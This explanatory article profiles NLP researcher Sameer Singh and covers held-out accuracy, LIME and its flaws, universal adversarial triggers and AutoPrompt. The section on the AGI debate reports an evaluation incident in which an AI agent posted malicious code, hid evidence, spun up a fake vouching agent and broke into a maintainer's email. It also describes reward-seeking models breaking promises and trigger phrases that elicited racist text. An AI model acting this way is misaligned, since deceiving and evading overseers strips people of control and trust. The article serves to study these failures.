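# Sameer Singh on explaining, testing and adversarially attacking NLP models

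## Who is Sameer Singh, and what has he said about the risks of AI?

Sameer Singh is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, and studies how these systems fail and how to detect their failures. He and several co-authors developed LIME (2016), a method for explaining a model's individual predictions; universal adversarial triggers (2019), short phrases that make a model err on almost any input; and CheckList (2020), a method for testing language systems the way engineers test software. He received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2014 and worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, according to his UC Irvine faculty page. His research group, the UCI NLP group, describes its aim as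 "probing, explaining, and fixing how language models fail". He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Envive, a company that sells AI agents to online retailers.

Spiffy is now called Envive, according to a notice on the company's biography page, Envive's *Sameer Singh*. Singh and three partners incorporated Spiffy towards the end of 2022 and raised about $6 million in its first year. Axios (2025) reported a further round of $15 million. GeekWire noted that one of the products is a copywriting agent that writes "brand-safe" text for product listings. Singh therefore has a commercial interest in some of the questions he speaks about, though his public remarks from the spring of 2022, unlike those from 2023 onwards, predate the company. In February 2025 he argued, in UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025), that developers who specialise a language model for one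 use can better control its behaviour, and that a single model shared by all merchants cannot quite guarantee what an agent will say on a brand's behalf. He may well be right, but Envive sells this kind of specialisation.

### Classifiers, language models and held-out accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Given a film review, it might return "positive" or "negative", usually with a probability for each. Developers train it on reviews that people have already labelled, rather than writing rules by hand. They run the reviews through the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output) until its answers match the labels as often as they can manage.

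A language model instead predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Singh explains in Murray's *Singh Gives the Lowdown on ChatGPT in Popular Mechanics Article* that training hides the next word in a sequence, has the model predict it, and updates the model after a wrong prediction to make the right word more likely. The model computes a probability P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) for each candidate token wₜ, and training reduces −log P for the token that actually came next, summed over a very large body of text. To write, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

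The two kinds of model overlap in practice, since a language model serves as a classifier when someone asks it whether a review is favourable. In the abstract of his public talk *How Language Models Work (and That's Why They Don't)*, Singh lists classifying, summarising, coding and conversation among the tasks a language model can do with little or no supervision. He adds that the way these models are built also causes fundamental limitations.

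Developers usually judge whether a classifier works by its held-out accuracy. They set aside part of the dataset before training, run the finished model on that part, and report the share of correct answers. A model can memorise its training examples, and testing it on new ones reveals this. If the held-out examples are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, the score is also an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on those cases, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n the number of examples. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a thousand held-out examples give a standard error of about one percentage point.

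But that argument depends heavily on its "if". Held-out examples are normally drawn at random from the dataset, which is rarely a random sample of the world, so any quirks in how someone collected the data will be present in both the training and the held-out examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which a classifier meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from.

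To see how such a model can score well, suppose two hospitals each supply half the X-rays, and 80% of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 20% at the second. A model that answers "pneumonia" for every image from the first hospital and "healthy" for every image from the second will be right 80% of the time on both the training and held-out images, without using any information about the lungs. At a third hospital where half the patients are ill, it will be right only about half the time. The model has relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but not outside it. Collecting more images from the same two hospitals would reduce the standard error but wouldn't fix this problem.

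Leaked signals do similar damage. These are clues to the answer that are present in the data but will be missing when somebody uses the model for real. One X-ray of a patient may be in the training data and another in the test data, so the model need only recognise the patient. File names may differ between sick and healthy cases. Language models are trained on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions, in which case the examples were never properly held out.

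Even on a sound dataset, accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor performance on particular kinds of sentence. A classifier of customer complaints might be right on 95% of ordinary sentences but only 45% of sentences containing a negation. If negations make up a tenth of the data, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. A second classifier that is right on 90% of both kinds would get the same score, although the first is wrong more often than right on sentences like "I would not call this a good service". Low held-out accuracy is still a reasonable ground for rejecting a model, since one that fails on familiar data is unlikely to succeed on unfamiliar data, but high accuracy is a much weaker ground for trusting one.

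### Outside testing, open models and ChatGPT

Singh's press comments in 2022 were largely about who gets to do the testing. He told Wired that Google, which was then offering outsiders limited demonstrations of its chatbot LaMDA, should consider inviting them to do more. UC Irvine's *Google Has a Plan to Stop Its New AI From Being Dirty* reproduces his comment that "there has to be more conversation about how they're making this safe". He wanted more conversation about the testing too, so that outsiders could contribute. The weaknesses of held-out accuracy lend his request some support, because a developer who gathers the data, trains the model and computes the score has no independent check on any of these steps.

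In the same year Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers could request the model and received its code and the notes and logbooks of its training along with it, but the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta's researchers thought the technology "premature for commercial deployment", according to the IEEE Spectrum article that BINUS University reposted in part. Singh's comments in that article, which UC Irvine's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* excerpts, were warm about the logbooks. He thought they might prove more useful to researchers than the model itself, and he hoped such openness would become the norm. (He had a past connection with the company: Meta acquired Bloomsbury Inc., a firm that Singh founded, as Envive mentions in his biography.)

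He was less enthusiastic about the restrictions. He said commercial access to at least the smaller models would help people understand their practical limits, and he suspected that companies' restrictions on access had "less to do with potential damage than claimed". He suggested that a ban or a paywall might instead be the only way for a company to justify building such a model financially. One can accept his point about learning from commercial use without sharing his suspicion about companies' motives.

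OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Early in 2023, Singh told Engadget that he was "pretty excited about the technology", a remark carried in UC Irvine's *How AI will change the way we search, for better or worse*. He had watched years of incremental growth where the public saw a sudden leap, and he thought it was good that people everywhere were using the results. But after a podcast interview in January 2023, he told Murray that the marketing of ChatGPT had failed to communicate how it worked, and that users needed to understand what such systems could do and, "more importantly, what it cannot do".

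In an interview for Popular Mechanics, published in print as *If AI Can Take Our Jobs* (Crisara, 2023), Singh was asked whether ChatGPT would take people's work overnight. "It's not happening", he replied, and he said that anyone who feared for Hollywood's screenwriters needed only to play with it for ten minutes. He called it a "very sophisticated guessing engine", which did not look answers up and tried only to produce what looked like the correct one. The phrase accurately describes how a language model first learns, but it omits the later training, in which developers reward the model for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. It also does not settle how capable a system can become by learning to guess well. Singh's forecast about jobs covered only the chatbot of early 2023 and a loss of work "overnight", and he gave no opinion about the following decade.

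A year later, in the February 2024 Science News article *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, Singh discussed alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model behave in line with human values and refuse harmful requests. He compared it to putting a pleasant mask on "something that's really huge and scary". He said that alignment leaves the underlying model much as it was, with the harmful information still in it, and that "you're just changing the way it expresses things". He also thought that people regarded language models too highly and should remember that they were not "hyperintelligent things". These are his latest known comments on the safety of language models in general; the interview of February 2025 concerned his company.

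### The dispute over AGI

Singh commented on the larger and more speculative dangers of AI in June 2023, in Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*. The article was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches human performance at any intellectual task, and the "Singularity", the idea that such a system might improve itself faster than people could follow. Singh said that when he heard of resources going to AGI and its long-term effects, he felt this was "taking away from the problems that actually matter". He believed that much of the community he worked with felt the same. This is his last known statement on the subject, so it is unclear whether he still holds this view.

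Singh pointed out that AGI has no consistent definition, which makes it hard to examine empirically. If two researchers can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies, no experiment can show them when the threshold is near or whether a precaution has worked. By contrast, researchers can count how often a model produces racist or false sentences, change the training, and count again. Models were already producing both in 2023, and the article also cited conflicts with copyright and privacy law and the first reports of layoffs. Singh also observed that a lot could happen to society without any threshold being crossed, so someone who waits for AGI before worrying may miss most of the damage. His view was not unusual in his profession. In a mid-2022 survey of 738 researchers by the think tank AI Impacts, 47% called a Singularity-like outcome unlikely or quite unlikely, while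 33% called it likely or quite likely.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the opposite opinion in the same article. He argues that nobody will ever be able to reliably predict what an AGI will do, that nobody can therefore reliably control one, and that the results could be catastrophic. He supported the then-recent call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but thought no pause would be long enough: "The only way to win is not to do it." His argument is an incomplete reply to Singh, because it explains why AGI would be dangerous if it came but takes for granted the concept that Singh found too vague to study.

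Paul Christiano's version is harder to dismiss on that ground. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training of models on human ratings and who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he defined an "AI takeover" without relying on the term AGI. In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Borderline cases are open to argument, but the definition depends on whether people can still stop the systems, which is a factual question. Christiano thinks the risk of this within three years is "high". He puts it at about 10% for the next year alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts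 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, gave a reason to expect trouble. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he said that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things", and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. The two lecturers are close to Singh's 2024 position on one point. They described training on human ratings as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for answers that people like. Singh had called alignment training a mask, though the lecturers draw a far more alarming conclusion than he did.

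The percentages are personal judgements, since no experiment produces a figure like 10%. Singh asked for something people can examine, and the incident Christiano described better meets that request. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. One incident cannot show how common such conduct is, but this one shows that an existing system deceived a human overseer, which in 2023 one could still classify as a long-term risk.

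Researchers have also begun to measure some of these once-distant worries in controlled experiments. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do what it believes its grader rewards even when its developers want something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one give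 the same answers, so an ordinary test score cannot distinguish them, just as it could not distinguish a model that detects pneumonia from one that recognizes hospitals.

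## How does LIME explain a prediction, and when can the explanation be trusted?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. For a text classifier, it produces a short list of words, each with a number that is positive if the word pushed the model towards a given label and negative if it pushed the model away. The list is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the prediction has been made. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed LIME partly because held-out accuracy can mislead. They mention a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to predict the label. A doctor would notice this leak on seeing the ID number at the top of an explanation.

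LIME treats the model as a black box, meaning it only sends inputs and reads outputs. The same software therefore works on a decision tree, a neural network or a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME begins by listing the distinct words of the text and recording each as present (1) or absent (0). The explanation uses only these words, though the classifier may work with something less readable, such as long vectors of numbers. LIME then makes perturbations, small deliberate changes to the input, by deleting words at random. According to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the standard software picks at random how many words to delete, picks that many words, and removes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 such copies, sends each to the classifier and records the probability it returns.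 It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probabilities from the words present.

In symbols, let x be the original text, z a perturbed copy, and f(z) the probability that the black box f gives the label on that copy. Let z′ be the row of ones and zeros that records which words z still contains. The explanation is a linear model g(z′) = w·z′ (plus a constant, in practice), where w holds one weight per word. LIME looks for the g that minimises

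Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over all the copies. The squared term measures how far the simple model misses the black box on each copy. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the closeness weight, in which D is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the bandwidth, controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity: zero if g uses at most K words, and infinite if it uses more. Trying every possible set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to exactly zero, and then refits the chosen words by least squares.

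The closeness weights are meant to give the explanation local fidelity, which means it matches the model's behaviour on inputs near x but may be quite wrong about inputs elsewhere. The measure of closeness is rather crude. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that, for text, the weight depends only on how many words LIME has deleted, so deleting "not" leaves a sentence just as close to the original as deleting "the".

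An invented example shows what a linear model can miss. Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "not good". The review has only four possible copies, so LIME can use them all. If they count equally, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.675, a weight of −0.45 for "not" and a weight of 0.05 for "good".

| Text | Black box: probability of "positive" | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.275 |
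| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.675 |

This explanation makes "good" look unimportant because its weight, 0.05, is the average of two large and opposite effects. The word raises the probability by 0.4 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.3 when it follows "not". The linear model has only one weight for each word, so it can't represent this interaction. More samples wouldn't help, because the fit already uses every possible text.

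The closeness weights change the answer. With the software's default bandwidth, the full text has a weight of 1, each single word about 0.5, and the empty text about 0.0003. The empty text then has almost no effect on the fit, which matches the other three texts and gives "not" a weight of −0.8 and "good" a weight of −0.3. These weights correctly describe what happens near "not good", but a reader who saw "good" listed as evidence against a positive review might well conclude that the classifier had mistaken it for a negative word. Mardaoui and Garreau observed such a change of sign in their own experiment, where the word "came" had a negative weight at a small bandwidth and a positive one at the default. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

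### Choosing which explanations to read

Explaining a single prediction reveals little about the model as a whole, and people won't read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which selects a few texts whose explanations the user should read. The user chooses how many, say ten. SP-LIME explains the prediction for every text in a collection and stores the size of each weight in a table W, with a row for each text and a column for each word. The importance of word j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so a word that appears in many explanations counts for more. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations.

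SP-LIME picks the text with the greatest coverage, then the text that adds most to it, and so on until the budget runs out. An explanation that repeats words already shown adds nothing, so the selection is varied. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Because of how importance is defined, a word that causes a bad error in one text out of a thousand will get a low score, and SP-LIME may never show it.

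### What the experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right words by using models whose important words they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words for both kinds of model on both datasets. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that LIME gives sensible weights for linear models and simple decision trees. Neither result extends to a large neural network, where there may be no short list of words to recover.

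In the newsgroups experiment, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its held-out accuracy was 94.0%, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand and trained another version, which had a lower held-out accuracy of 88.6%. To test the classifiers in real use, they then collected 819 web pages for each class. The original classifier got 57.3% of these right, not much better than chance, and the cleaned one got 69.0%.

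Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw six-word explanations of six documents from each classifier and chose which classifier would do better in the real world. They chose well, and did best when SP-LIME selected the documents. They also did well with explanations from a cruder method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction flips, so some of the benefit came from showing people the words at all. In a follow-up, other workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took just under eleven minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

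In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to call anything in snow a wolf. They showed 27 graduate students 10 of its predictions, including two errors, on a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

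This is a large change, but the experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. The researchers deliberately gave the classifier one obvious flaw that a highlighted patch of image could reveal. The same students answered twice and there was no control group, so some may have changed their minds because they had longer to think, or because being asked again made them suspicious. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or just makes them warier of both. The newsgroups experiment is better evidence on that point because the workers had to choose between two models.

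### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text and model can produce different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. Their results were worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. They compared runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. The average for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. (Two lists of five that have two features in common score 0.25.)

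Their remedy is to keep adding perturbed copies until a statistical test indicates that the same features would probably be selected again. This raised the two averages to 1.0 and 0.78, but it could use up to 100,000 copies, compared with 1,000 for ordinary LIME. Short texts seem to need fewer copies. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that explanations of film reviews varied a good deal with fewer than 4,000 copies and stabilized above that, which is somewhat reassuring because the default is 5,000.

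*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), which Singh co-authored, adds a margin of uncertainty to each weight in LIME and in SHAP, a popular relative of LIME that uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The LIME version, BayesLIME, assumes that the black box's output equals the linear model's prediction plus a random error, which is smaller for copies closer to the original. From this it computes a 95% credible interval for each weight, a range that should contain the value LIME would produce with unlimited samples. Intervals calculated from 100 copies contained the value obtained from 10,000 copies between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the dataset. The method also estimates how many more copies a user needs for a given precision. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies. On average, explanations from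 the new methods were 53% more stable than those from LIME and SHAP.

A narrow interval only means that LIME has estimated the best linear fit precisely, and that fit may not describe how the model works. In the "not good" example with equal weights, the interval for "good" would narrow around 0.05 as LIME drew more samples. BayesLIME also reports a separate error term for the mismatch between the linear model and the black box, and this term would stay large in the example. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues concede that a linear explanation may fail where the model is highly non-linear, so it makes sense to check the error term before using the intervals.

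### Sentences that nobody would write

Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences has seen little such text, so its output may reveal how it handles fragments rather than how it classifies the original sentence. What replaces a deleted part also matters. *GLIME* (2023) reports that different replacements led LIME to different "most influential" features, even with more than 2,000 samples.

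In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a large language model fill the gaps instead. The language model keeps some words fixed and replaces the others so that the sentence stays fluent. Half of the new sentences should keep the original label and half should reverse it. LIME then fits its linear model to the results as before. Twenty sentences are enough for one explanation. The researchers tested the method on 150 examples, comparing its weights with the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. Their main score is the chance that the method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.510 and the new method scored 0.681. On a task about spotting ungrammatical sentences, LIME scored 0.255 and the new method scored 0.598.

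These figures probably overstate the case against LIME. Its score of 0.255 is far worse than guessing, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, higher than the new method's score. LIME's weights evidently contained information about the sentences, and the comparison may have mishandled their sign. Using human judgement as the standard is also a problem. If a classifier relies on "Posting", a faithful explanation should list that word, but it would score lower for doing so because no annotator would choose it. Still, the objection to broken sentences is sound, and the remedy is sensible for short texts.

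### Should anyone be explaining black boxes at all?

The errors so far have been accidental, but a developer may also have reasons to hide how a model works. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard, Singh and colleagues showed that a biased classifier can be designed so that both methods' explanations make it look innocuous.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining black boxes is the wrong approach for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell in which cases. An explanation can also reproduce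 every prediction and still give false reasons. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could receive the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black".

Her alternative is to build models that people can read from the start. She calls it a myth that this reduces accuracy, as many researchers assume, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences. She suggests a law against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise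 and computation to build, and that companies have little reason to sell models that customers could easily copy.

Ribeiro and colleagues had offered a partial answer two years earlier. They wrote that a model with five or ten features may suit a medical score but not text, where the meaning is spread over thousands of possible words. This seems right, and COMPAS is not evidence against it. They also noted that LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the perturbed copies and show the result to users, so users may have some sign of its errors.

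How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. A developer who learns from LIME that "Posting" matters can delete the word from a thousand messages and count how many predictions change, so the explanation only has to suggest something worth testing. Rudin herself says that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray model that picked up on the type of scanning equipment. Her objection is strong when a defendant receives a list of weights from a court's risk score, because the defendant cannot check it.

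### LIME in 2025 and 2026

*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), summarises guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors. The guidance suggests that insurers might deploy complex AI systems if they also use tools such as LIME or Shapley values (the quantities behind SHAP), while recognising the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the tools' known problems. They would still let firms use a poorly explained model that performs better, given adequate safeguards, so they accept the trade-off that Rudin disputes.

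In medicine, the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes LIME and SHAP as the most popular post hoc tools and applies LIME to a classifier of medical notes. The word "no" contributed most to a prediction of "no abnormality". This is somewhat reassuring, but the effect of "no", like that of "not" in "not good", depends on what follows it, and a single weight can't express this.

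Large language models make LIME harder to use. They produce whole passages rather than one probability, so the user has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer. They also process long documents, which greatly increases the computation LIME needs. With the default settings, explaining one answer about a 10,000-word contract would require the model to process 5,000 copies of roughly 5,000 words each, or 25 million words. *Focus-LIME* (2026) adapts the method to long inputs, particularly medical and legal documents, by using a proxy to select which perturbed copies to examine. Mihaila and colleagues tested their fluent version of LIME only on short texts and on classifiers built from BERT, a 2018 language model.

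Another option is to ask a language model to explain the prediction. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes language models as promising post hoc explainers that need no special expertise, but notes that researchers warn against taking their output directly as an explanation. Models can write convincing reasons that don't match the computation behind an answer.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Singh and his colleagues built to answer questions about classifiers of tabular data. A user might ask how important body mass index is to a diabetes prediction. The system uses a language model only to translate the question into a command. Ordinary software then runs several explanation methods and returns the most faithful result. In a comparison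 with a conventional dashboard, 73% of healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel, compared with 54% of graduate students in machine learning. The best translator matched the intended command exactly on only 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, so a user may sometimes receive a sound explanation of something they didn't ask about.

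## What do universal adversarial triggers reveal about a model?

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) developed a way to find triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and tried it on four tasks. Most earlier attacks on NLP models altered one input at a time, so each success, like a LIME explanation, concerned a single prediction. A trigger that causes thousands of wrong predictions must exploit something the model does generally, and its tokens may hint at what that is.

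### Searching for a phrase

Let a be the trigger, t an input text, f the model and ỹ the output the attacker wants. The search looks for

a* = argminₐ E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))],

where a; t is the text with the trigger in front of it, and the average E runs over the inputs in the dataset. The loss L is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability, so the best trigger is the phrase with the lowest average loss for the target output. Because this is an average, a trigger may still fail on some inputs. Wallace and colleagues measured how often their triggers worked on examples that the search had not used.

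A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases, which is too many to test, so the search uses gradients to narrow the choice. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. The search can then estimate which substitute words would lower the loss most and test only those on the model.

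Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, whereas LIME needs only black-box access. Using a finished trigger requires neither, because anyone can paste it in front of a text. The trigger may also work on models other than the one used to find it, which researchers call transfer.

### What the triggers did

For film reviews, the search returned the words "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express sentiment, because putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove little.

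In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The researchers attacked models trained on SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, by putting one word in front of the hypothesis. Adding "nobody" cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.49% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which wasn't used to find the word, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

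The question-answering models pick their answer out of a paragraph. The trigger for these models contained a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and the search chose the words around it. An attack counted as a success only if the model returned exactly the planted answer. The 72% success rate on "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a shortened trigger and a second model. The original trigger worked 31.6% of the time on BiDAF, the model the researchers built it for, and 49.7% of the time on a model that represents words with a system called ELMo. They then queried the ELMo model to find which words to delete, and the shortened trigger reached 72.9%. This result doesn't show pure transfer, since they had tuned the trigger on the ELMo model's responses.

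GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, writes free text, so the researchers looked for a trigger phrase that made racist content more likely. A small version of GPT-2 wrote 100 samples after the trigger, and the researchers labeled 63% of them explicitly racist. The trigger's most loaded word, used alone, produced such text in only 2% of samples. A version of GPT-2 about three times as large wrote explicitly racist text in 58% of samples after the same trigger. The researchers were searching for the worst case, so the 63% does not measure how often GPT-2 wrote racist text in ordinary use. CheckList's developers say their own tests do not cover the worst case.

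### Words that give away the label

"Nobody" works as a trigger because of how people made SNLI. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had fallen into habits, such as negating the premise to write a contradiction or replacing "dog" with "animal" to write an entailment. These habits left spurious correlations in the dataset, which researchers call annotation artifacts. A simple classifier that never saw the premise got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

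Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]. The value is high when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and most of the other trigger words were near the top for the label they produced. The researchers also tested words as triggers that they had chosen only for their high score, and one of these, "tv", cut a model's accuracy on entailment examples to 1.45%. This is better evidence than "nobody", because a person might reasonably take "nobody" in front of a sentence as a denial, while it is hard to imagine anyone reading "tv" that way.

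Held-out accuracy could hardly have revealed the problem. According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), an SNLI hypothesis that contains a negation is a contradiction 58.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. But only 1.1% of entailment examples contain a negation, so a model that called every negated hypothesis a contradiction would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy on them. The trigger exposes the problem by adding a negation word to every entailment example.

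The attack largely failed to turn other labels into entailment. On contradiction examples, the five most harmful words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model, and where researchers broke down the errors, nearly all the wrong predictions were neutral. With "joyously" in front of the hypothesis, one model labelled 0.03% of contradiction examples as entailment, compared with 5.10% without it. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognise entailment partly by the words that premise and hypothesis share. Gururangan and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair and will usually reduce it. If this is right, the models resisted the attack because they relied on a second shortcut, so failing to find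 triggers is weak evidence that a model is sound.

Artifacts have been hard to remove. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the leading signs of contradiction, and its training method lowered a measure of reliance on such shortcuts only from 49.85% to 45.00%. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't seem to help either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), two classifiers trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

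### Matching the question word

Word associations explain much less of the attack on question answering. Wallace and colleagues made triggers from words that often occur near the answers to each type of question, and kept the best of 20 for each type. On the whole, these did only slightly better than the planted answer alone. They then cut every question to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and again applied the triggers found by search. The table gives the percentage of questions for which BiDAF returned the planted answer.

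| Question | Planted answer alone | Best phrase from word associations | Searched trigger | Searched trigger, question cut to one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 | 100 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 100 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 | 100 |

The model apparently selects a phrase of the right type, such as a date for "when", in surroundings that resemble those of an answer. The rest of the question offers some protection, since the triggers failed more than half the time when it was included. The particular answer mattered little, and the "where" trigger worked slightly better when "los angeles" replaced "new york". The order of the surrounding words could matter a great deal. Shuffling them cut the "why" trigger's success from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%.

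### AutoPrompt

The same kind of search can find words that help a model give the right answer. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), again including Singh, used it to study what language models had learned before further training for a particular task. They rewrote each task as a sentence with a gap, added a few words shared by all inputs, and chose the words that made the correct answers most probable. With these prompts, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. On a test of factual knowledge, another model, BERT, gave the right first answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt.

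Shin and colleagues describe prompting as giving a lower bound on what a model knows, because a low score may only mean that the prompt was bad. The bound is not entirely secure, though, because the search for prompts learns from labelled examples and may put some of the answer into the prompt. The researchers kept known answers out of their factual prompts for this reason, and they admit that on unbalanced data the prompts often just favoured the most common label.

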